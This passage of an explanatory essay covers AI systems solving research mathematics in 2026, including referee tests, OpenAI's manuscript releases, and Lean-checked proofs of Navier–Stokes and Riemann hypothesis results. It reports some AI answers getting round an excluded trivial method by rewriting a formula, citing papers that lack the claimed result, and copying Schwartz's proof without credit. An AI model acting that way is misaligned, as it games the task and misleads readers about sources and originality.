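The organisers had tested public models beforehand, and their comments on the answers give an idea of the difficulties the judges faced. Problem 2 asks for a single function that works for every member of a large family. Some answers built a different function for each member, which is an easier problem that already had a well-known solution. A formal statement would have caught the mistake, because the order of "for every" and "there exists" is part of the code.

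Lean would have been less help with problem 3, which asks for a random process whose long-run frequencies match a certain formula. The models often used a standard method that works for any formula, because it builds the formula into the rules of the process. The problem excluded this method as trivial, but some answers used it anyway by writing the formula in an equivalent form. To prevent this in Lean, someone would have had to define "trivial" precisely enough to cover every such rewriting.

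Other errors were just hard to find. Mohammed Abouzaid could tell from the outlines of two answers to problem 8, which he had posed, that each must contain a gap. He found the gap in one of them only after a careful reading.

### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

The organisers never formally graded the February attempts. In June they ran a second batch of ten problems as a proper test, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and got 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. They recruited 30 experts, three for each problem, who met at Harvard for two days. At least two experts reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it.

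Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry. The referees often found that solutions covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but gave too little on the hardest one. Some solutions cited "standard arguments" for a key claim, and others cited papers that didn't contain the result.

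Thirty experts for two days is 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's tokens for all ten problems cost $117. The referees were unusually well matched to the problems, because the people who set the problems had suggested whom to ask.

### August: ten results, all in Lean

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the company chose problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. One of them, Erdős problem 183, concerns joining every pair of points in a set with a line in one of k colours. If there are enough points, some three must form a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. This takes 6 points for two colours and 17 for three. OpenAI's model proved that the number needed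 grows faster than any exponential in k.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and people then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts totalling 249 pages. The model also wrote the Lean proofs, with some help from staff, and OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI also published the model's account of how it found each proof.

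Quartz reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry` and concludes that every step is verified. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the absence of `sorry` doesn't rule out extra axioms or a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs in the six weeks after the release. OpenAI published the files under an open licence, so anyone can run them through the corrected kernel and the independent checkers.

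Someone also has to read the ten formal statements, some of which are much harder than others. The statement about coloured triangles involves only points, colours and a growth rate. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups are uniquely determined by their von Neumann algebras (infinite-dimensional systems of operators that can be built from a group). A reader has to check the Lean definitions of those objects before trusting that the theorem is the right one, though this is still far less work than refereeing 249 pages.

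OpenAI writes that the total number of tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 for each of the ten results. Willison (2026) misreported this as less than $2,000 for each result. The $200 average is plausible, since several of Astra's successful attempts on Erdős problems cost Epoch AI about that much.

The $2,000 covers only finding the solutions, not producing the manuscripts or the Lean proofs. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. If failures took about 98 per cent of the money, as in Epoch AI's runs, the ten results would have cost around $100,000. OpenAI's problems and methods were different, though, so the real figure could be far from that.

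### October: 722 manuscripts

In September OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. It published the results on 6 October as 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed roughly how many problems the model had tried. The total was about 4,000, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

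| | February | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problems | Outside mathematicians | OpenAI | OpenAI, perhaps with its model |
| Problems tried | 10 | Not disclosed | About 4,000 |
| Published | 10 attempts | 10 results | 722 manuscripts in 372 families |
| With a Lean proof | None | All | 300 of the 719 not withdrawn |

The 372 families amount to about 9 per cent of the problems tried. This is only a rough success rate, because one problem can lead to several manuscripts and OpenAI left out results it thought minor.

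The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers even to approximate the best solution to certain problems. They also include an answer to a question about von Neumann algebras that had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

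OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation.

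Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, it could have found the mistake a day or two earlier by finishing the audit before it published. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that the company should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

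### Did the Lean proofs make a difference?

The three withdrawn manuscripts almost certainly had no Lean proof. Lean's kernel would have rejected the sign error, and with a correct Lean proof of the same theorem, OpenAI could have kept the result and corrected the written proof. If none of the three had a Lean proof, OpenAI withdrew 3 of about 420 manuscripts without one, or 0.7 per cent.

The true error rate is probably higher than 0.7 per cent, which counts only the errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects possibly serious errors in some of the proofs without Lean versions. The 14 revisions don't help us compare the proofs with and without Lean versions, because a manuscript with a perfect Lean proof can still contain an outdated citation or a muddled explanation.

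OpenAI did not choose at random which results to formalise. Kevin Buzzard, of the Fermat project, went through 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. According to Infobae, he thought seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. If he meant one of all 30, that is far below the overall rate, at which about a dozen would have had one. A likely reason is that Mathlib has more of the definitions for some fields than for others. The formalised results may therefore also be easier to state or closer to well-studied mathematics, and they might have contained fewer errors even without Lean.

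These manuscripts account for many of the solved problems on Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel that OpenAI had consulted, said that the release contained solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it did not endorse the solutions.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying text is correct. The Indian Express reports that a preprint claims the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result follows a different argument from the paper it accompanies. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to one who wants to learn the method, because the prose may describe an argument that doesn't work.

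### Which results matter

Mathematicians cannot use Lean to decide which of the 719 results to read. OpenAI published a guide of about 40 pages that listed the abstracts, but Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even that overwhelming. Buzzard's figure of seven out of 30 suggests that experts will set aside most of the manuscripts even in their own field.

Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific, or went so much against what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed the problems itself. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI has begun to take over choosing research questions, though mathematicians still have to decide whether those questions were worth asking.

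The quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

### Credit

The June test has the clearest example of correct mathematics that fails to give credit. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently solved an old problem about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he restated the problem in a different mathematical setting, so that a system could not simply quote his theorem.

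Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's published proof. They kept his labels for the parts of the figure, and one copied his terminology almost line by line. Two did not cite his paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. One of the two that left it out did cite older work on the problem, and a referee, evidently Schwartz himself, wrote that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited.

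All three solutions passed, and a proof-checking kernel would have passed them too. The organisers had told the referees not to fail a correct, comprehensible solution for bad citations, though they noted that a journal would probably have rejected one of these solutions immediately.

Copying is sometimes harder to spot. In February a public model answered Tamara Kolda's question with a better method than her own, and she learned only by searching the literature that the main idea came from an existing paper. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the October manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better, so the problem may lessen as models improve.

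OpenAI and its critics also disagree about who the author of such a proof is. OpenAI argues that it would be dishonest to put a human name on a proof that an AI system generated entirely. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for credit and responsibility to stay with people, because an AI result rests on the work of many mathematicians even when nobody can trace whose. In practice the two sides agree on responsibility, which OpenAI accepts for the ten August results, but disagree about credit. Both have a case, since a human byline would hide how OpenAI found the proof and a byline for the model would hide the people whose ideas it used.

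David Bachman, a mathematician who blogs as profbachman, thinks some loss of credit is unavoidable. By custom, a paper cites the results it uses directly but not the results those depend on. If most new proofs come from AI systems, human work will end up further down the chain of citations, even when every system cites its sources properly.

### Who will referee them?

Refereeing the 719 remaining manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert-days at the rate of the June test, which was a day and a half of expert time per solution. Refereeing only those without a Lean proof would take about 640. A large profession could manage this if the work were spread evenly, but each manuscript needs one of the few people who know its subject. The work could also take much longer, because the June solutions were short and answered questions whose authors already knew a proof.

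OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, instead of submitting them to journals, so no editor is responsible for finding referees to check the proofs. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, objects to the company leaving researchers to check large numbers of unverified proofs without pay. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, but gave no dates in its announcement.

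The warnings about journals are still mostly forecasts. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model that works at the level of a Fields Medallist becomes available for $100 a month. Leslie Ann Goldberg, who heads computer science at Oxford, worries that easily produced but wrong drafts will clutter the literature and that later work will build on them. The October sign error spread this way on a small scale, from one manuscript to two others, before anyone outside OpenAI could use them.

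Formal proofs would remove part of this load. The Leiden Declaration recommends that authors provide them where feasible, to make reviewing easier. But a referee would still have to judge whether the result is new, whether it matters and whether the paper explains it.

### Tao's argument about abundance

Terence Tao thinks mathematicians will struggle even if every proof is correct. He makes the argument in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao 2026), an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but they also want to understand the world, develop new theories and train students. For centuries these goals went together, because solving a hard problem usually required inventing a technique that others then learned, taught and applied. Counting solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of overall progress.

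AI systems could break that link, because they can solve a problem without anyone learning anything. Tao applies Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. After someone finds a proof, he says, people have to verify it, write it up clearly, digest and accept it, and finally work it into the textbooks, usually with a better proof. AI has sped up the first stages far more than the later ones, so he expects "proof indigestion", with correct proofs piling up faster than anyone can absorb them. Problem sites such as the Erdős one already hold dozens of AI proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to check.

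Tao thinks better AI writing would solve only part of this. When a person writes a proof, the hard parts tend to leave signs of where to slow down, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology to the reader. A polished AI proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so it is pleasant to read but difficult to learn from. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. By this standard, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even if a kernel has accepted it.

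He went further in a lecture called "Math 2.0" at Caltech on 9 October, three days after the big release. According to The Indian Express, he said that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but are not the destination. If a machine solves a problem too quickly, mathematicians may never develop the ideas they would have found while working on it.

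Bachman raises a difficulty for this position. Suppose the Riemann hypothesis is true but its shortest proof is ten billion lines long. A machine might find and verify that proof, but no human could read it in a lifetime. By Tao's standard the proof would never be complete, yet mathematicians would know that the hypothesis is true and could use it. The Leiden Declaration suggests that preserving mathematical values may be worth a delay in getting results. Bachman replies that in a case like this, mathematicians would never get the result at all.

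Mathematicians do sometimes absorb a new proof quickly. Within about ten weeks of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, other researchers had written at least five papers that built on it. Besides the work on sums and products, they applied its ideas to communication between computers and to the time needed to find the furthest pair in a set of points. But that proof was short, and outside experts had already simplified it. It isn't clear that anyone could do the same for hundreds of results at once.

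### What mathematicians want done

Sixteen researchers drafted the Leiden Declaration after a conference in September 2025 and published it on 2 June, before the August and October releases. According to the Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, their main concerns are that AI systems produce plausible but wrong proofs that burden reviewers, that these systems often fail to cite the work they draw on, and that researchers without access to them may lose out on jobs and funding. The drafters also advise governments not to believe the hype, since AI companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the drafters, told AFP that the companies are using mathematics to attract investment (Geo News, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

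In September, mathematicians whom OpenAI had approached about an advisory board set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the members are unpaid and that OpenAI has no say in what they publish. The group asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If they continue, it asks them to release significant results responsibly and be open about the model. A week later, OpenAI published some of the model's reasoning and its computing costs, but not the prompts or the model's name.

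The Association for Human Mathematics wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It described the publication of more than 700 files at once as a show of power rather than scholarship, and objected to announcing results before people start checking them. Sutherland's criticism is narrower. He would like OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help mathematicians see where the difficulties still lie.

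Others are enthusiastic. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said that the day of the October release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and rated the release above the Navier–Stokes result. Tao also uses AI tools, but he objects that companies are setting the terms of their use. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports him telling the congress that mathematicians should decide for themselves where AI belongs in their work.

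Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to try to turn such views into policy. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for universities to change what they reward as the relative value of different kinds of work shifts. It also recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice rather than replace it, and that experts in each subject guide the formal libraries. The group warned that many of the changes it proposed may add to faculty workloads for a while.

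## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, autumn 2026: proofs checked before they are understood

When the Harvard group met in October 2026, OpenAI had already announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with a paper and a Lean proof. Four weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

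### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. The main one gives the rate at which the velocity u changes at each point:

∂u/∂t = −(u·∇)u − ∇p + ν∆u + f

The first term on the right describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can squeeze that motion into smaller and faster whirls. The others describe the pressure p; the viscosity ν, or internal friction, which smooths out differences in velocity; and any outside force f, such as stirring. A second equation expresses the condition that the fluid can't be compressed.

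The difficulty is whether friction always prevents a blow-up, in which the solution stops being smooth after a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how friction can prevent one. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. After t seconds it equals 1/(1 − t), so it becomes infinite after one second. If friction subtracts twice the quantity from that rate, the starting rate is 1 − 2 = −1 and the quantity shrinks towards zero. In a fluid, growth and friction compete at every point of space, and a blow-up happens if growth overcomes friction somewhere.

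The official prize statement, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, accepts a proof of any one of four results. Two say that with no outside force the solution stays smooth forever, one in infinite space and one for a flow that repeats periodically. The other two say that, in those same settings, some smooth starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. The force has to stay smooth throughout, so the breakdown can't be built into the force itself. A proof of breakdown with a smooth force therefore answers the official prize question, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

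### Two announcements on one day

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a blow-up with a smooth force in both settings. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts the reported cost at $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. That is about 50 times the list price of the tokens in the Fermat run. ENTER.CO also says that OpenAI solved "part of" the problem, while Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls it a solution. The result is a solution under the prize rules, but only a partial one for readers who care mainly about the unforced fluid.

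Hours earlier Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had published three results on related equations, also with smooth forces. They did this work privately, not for their employers.

| Equations | What they describe | Who announced a blow-up | Lean check on 8 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous media | Fluid seeping through a material such as sand | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Finished |
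| Boussinesq | Fluid whose lighter parts rise | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Finished |
| Euler, in three dimensions | Fluid without viscosity | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Finished |
| Hypo-dissipative Navier–Stokes | Fluid with weakened viscosity | Alpöge and Buckmaster, who held back the paper | Unfinished |
| Navier–Stokes | Fluid with ordinary viscosity | OpenAI | Finished |

Only the result in the last row counts for the prize. Each team ran its own Lean check, which is weaker evidence than the outside checks that followed the Riemann announcement in November.

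### A Lean file as a claim of priority

Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, not to himself or a language model. They had spent several years producing blow-ups with rough forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to extend the method to smooth forces, and had the Boussinesq and Euler results on 15 August. Buckmaster calls the first proof a model produced the most horrendous he has ever read, but they had verified it in Lean by 22 August. They then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. Seventeen days later they still had no version they were happy with, and Buckmaster described the Euler paper they published as "AI slop".

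He had not wanted to publish this way. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the pair had decided not to rush out a Lean certificate with an unpolished preprint, because people should first read an argument presented in the normal way. Three days later he learned on a call that OpenAI had a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations. By his account, OpenAI's staff eventually agreed that they had sent their first prompt only days before, after information about his work had reached the company. He says he has not seen their proof, does not know whether OpenAI used his data, and is not accusing anyone.

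Credit for a theorem usually goes to whoever first publishes a proof that others can follow. A Lean proof can establish priority sooner, since anyone can run it and confirm that the proof was complete when it was posted. Scientists once used anagrams for this purpose, as Robert Hooke did in 1676 when he published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, which he decoded two years later. The anagram could show that Hooke had known the law in 1676, but not that the law was right. A Lean file shows both, as long as its formal statement matches the theorem.

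Lean verification already affected what people published in September. According to Computational Complexity, Alpöge and Buckmaster released the three results that Lean had verified and held back the fourth because its verification had not finished. The fourth also lacked a presentable paper, but they published the Euler result with a paper that Buckmaster considered bad, so a finished Lean proof mattered more to the decision than a readable explanation.

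A dated Lean file can't show who had the idea, or whether one team heard about the other's idea. Lean's check of the proof doesn't record Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's contribution, so Buckmaster had to argue for it himself, saying that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that the newsletter Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. The announcement got little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

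### What the Riemann hypothesis says

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in this formula never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. The square root of a million is 1,000, well above the error of 130.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a number s above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. When extended to complex numbers a + bi, the function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for well-understood reasons, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that a is exactly ½ at all of those other points. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave's height is roughly xᵃ. A single zero with a = 0.6 would allow errors in estimates of the count to grow like x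 to the power 0.6, which is about 4,000 when x is a million.

Computers had found enormous numbers of zeros on the line, but a proof has to cover all of them. Alpöge also claims the generalised hypothesis, which is the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are used to study primes grouped by remainder, for example those that leave 1 and those that leave 3 when divided by 4. Many other functions have their own Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge expects the method to extend to more of these with more time, but the Lean theorems go no further than the Dirichlet case.

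### Six weeks with Claude

In August 2026 Anthropic published a smaller result of Claude's about the zeros of the zeta function, which Alpöge helped examine. Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed before it reached this result. It also quoted James Maynard, a Fields Medallist, who saw no path from any of those approaches to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes Alpöge's note at length, his timeline of the proof begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement about a "Stepanov determinant", made the day the company released its 722 manuscripts. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) adds that Alpöge was trying various routes through the distribution of primes by 20 October, got the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, and reached the generalised version on 16 November. If the OpenAI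 result did prompt the work, at least one item from that release was put to use within six weeks.

Stepanov's method, from the late 1960s, proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The proof there requires showing that a certain set of points is not too large. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point in the set, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each point, there can be at most 100 points. You show that a zero repeats by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knew what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

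Alpöge says he steered the work toward combining two quite different ideas that had succeeded in a simplified setting, and found the situation in the real problem that resembled that setting. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, of a kind related to the modular forms in Wiles's proof, into another. Each lift in the chain does the job of one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested the chain's length, which is about the square root of X when the sum runs over primes and their powers up to X, or about 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expects this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

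Nobody else can check this division of the credit the way they can check the proof. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he did not say in his announcement which version he used.

### Why there was no paper

Mint (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names higher-rank automorphic forms as one of the areas he had not mastered. He released the Lean code instead of a very long text that few people could read, and said he would work on understanding, simplifying and explaining the argument.

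Mint also repeats as fact that the work produced over 250,000 pages, a figure that was apparently a joke and is not a reliable measure of the proof. The measured size is 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, only about a third more than the agents needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, where the mathematics was already known. Much of such a total is established results that Mathlib lacks, so the line count is a poor guide to the length of the new idea. Alpöge expects that others will soon simplify the argument massively.

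Without a proof checker, he would have had trouble persuading anyone to take the result seriously. He had no paper for a referee to read, and he couldn't explain all of the argument himself. His employer had also gone public the day before, which gave sceptics a reason to suspect that the claim was made for publicity. He called the timing "horrible".

### Two days of checking

The main record of the checks is *RH Lean proof* (Sutherland, 2026), a log kept at MIT that times each test as it finishes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks on his university's servers. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to the scripts so that others can repeat the checks.

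| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | Sutherland finishes compiling all 175,187 files, with no errors |
| 18:17 | Lean's official kernel finishes rechecking every file and rejects none |
| 19:06 | The independent checker nanoda accepts the full exported proof after 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| By 22:05 | con-leche accepts the exported proof, in about 3 minutes 15 seconds, and lean4lean accepts every file |
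| 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |
| During 21 November | Rubinstein's compilation, axiom list, kernel recheck and nanoda run have all finished without errors |
| 22 November, 16:10 | Sutherland's log includes a matching rebuild of the proof, while some full rechecks are still running |

The checks went smoothly except that, according to Head Topics, five files at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on calculation steps. They passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared his 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which rules out a doctored Mathlib that redefined the zeta function.

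*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, goes through four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The criteria are that the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

The first criterion is the one that needs people. Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis, which is short:

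```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Lean, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every complex number s where the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to return a value. Most of what a reader has to trust is in `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib defines elsewhere. Loeffler and Stoll described that work before any proof of the hypothesis existed, so they could not have adjusted the definition to suit one. Experts in Lean and number theory had also vetted it. Sutherland tested it further by trying to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, since a wrong definition would probably make some of them fail.

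The other three criteria are mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. Volunteers wrote a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools, the comparator and a matching function in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in that file. Several checkers then accepted the exported proof, including the two that come with proofs of their own correctness, con-leche and con-ron.

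The extra checkers mattered more than usual because Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, whose kernel may still have had three more bugs that the developers fixed in 4.34.0. A proof that exploited one of those bugs would also have had to pass nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model helped to write the proof. This is a fairly small problem, because a kernel gives the same result whoever starts it, and others can repeat the runs without Claude. The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the export was still going a day later. By then the kernel had already accepted every file separately, and other people may have finished checking the export sooner.

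Understanding AI writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. A mistake in Mathlib's definition could also undermine it, but that is very unlikely after so much scrutiny. The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is now about as good as evidence for a theorem gets, and people assembled nearly all of it within a day without having to follow the argument.

### Explaining the proof

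Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet. Attempts to understand it began immediately, with AI systems doing much of the writing.

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and it covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. The guide derives the hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical analysis and proves none of them outright. Lean has verified the whole argument, so the thirteen are gaps in the explanation, not the proof. The guide also works through the simplest case in full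 and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

nasqret (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the proof into 14 parts and links them to the code. Its outline has one hard step and two standard ones.

The hard step gives an upper limit, slightly above the square root of x, on how far certain combinations of prime sums can stray from their expected values. The limit holds throughout windows that run from some number Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to a million. Such windows occur arbitrarily far out, and the proof doesn't need the limit to hold everywhere. This step uses the chains of theta lifts, along with tools familiar to Wiles's successors, such as Galois representations.

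The second step uses calculus to show that a zero to the right of the ½ line would push the sums above the limit somewhere in those windows, so there are no zeros on the right. The third step uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs every zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

The atlas could have Lean check the last two steps separately, assuming the window estimate. That shows a mathematician where to look, since everything surprising is in the estimate, but not why the estimate holds.

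Shorter versions had also appeared by 25 November. Rubinstein's page links to a check of a shortened proof, and a programmer had posted lsernau's *grh-lean*, described as a short Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A shorter Lean proof is quicker to check and gives people less to read, but it can still be as hard to follow as AlphaProof's olympiad solutions were.

### Using the theorem without understanding it

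Mathematicians can already use the result. Hundreds of papers prove theorems that hold if the hypothesis, or its generalised form, is true, and these conditions are no longer needed. For example, Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalised hypothesis holds. With a later refinement, about 106,000 short calculations are enough to test a 100-digit number. People who rely on this test need to know only that the hypothesis is true.

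Other benefits of a proof depend on understanding it. Hector Pasten, who also commented on the October manuscripts, told Scientific American that a correct and understood proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", because it would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may well contain one, but according to Understanding AI it is too early to say, because the proof is so long, broad and rough.

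### Forecasts and reactions

Few people saw the result coming. According to thezvi, Tao had suggested 35 days earlier that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof in 2035. Understanding AI reports that a panel of people with strong forecasting records gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One exception was Matt Schwartz, who bet in December 2024 on a proof by the end of 2026 and won $200. Litt took the other side of an even-money bet on the same question and lost.

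Some reactions were about AI more than mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary". He expects the methods to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Understanding AI considers it equally possible that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The proof can't settle the question, because mathematics is the field where testing is most definite.

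The Association for Human Mathematics, which had called for a boycott of OpenAI, protested against presenting such work as progress in mathematics. ENTER.CO reports that other researchers saw this as a profession defending its own interests.

### A human manuscript of 940 pages

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford made public another claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of about 940 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and still has problems.

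Mathematicians are checking the proof by reading it. At the pace of First Proof's June referees, who spent a day and a half on at most 12 pages, one expert would need more than 100 working days. It could take much longer if repairs to one chapter change later chapters.

The certified Lean proof shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, but not that his argument is correct. A wrong argument can have a true conclusion, as the first version of Wiles's proof did. Agents could in principle formalise Masullo's manuscript, but it is unfinished, unlike the exposition they followed for Fermat's Last Theorem. If his proof turns out to be right, it will have an author who can explain it, which Alpöge's proof lacked in November.

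### The Clay Institute's rules

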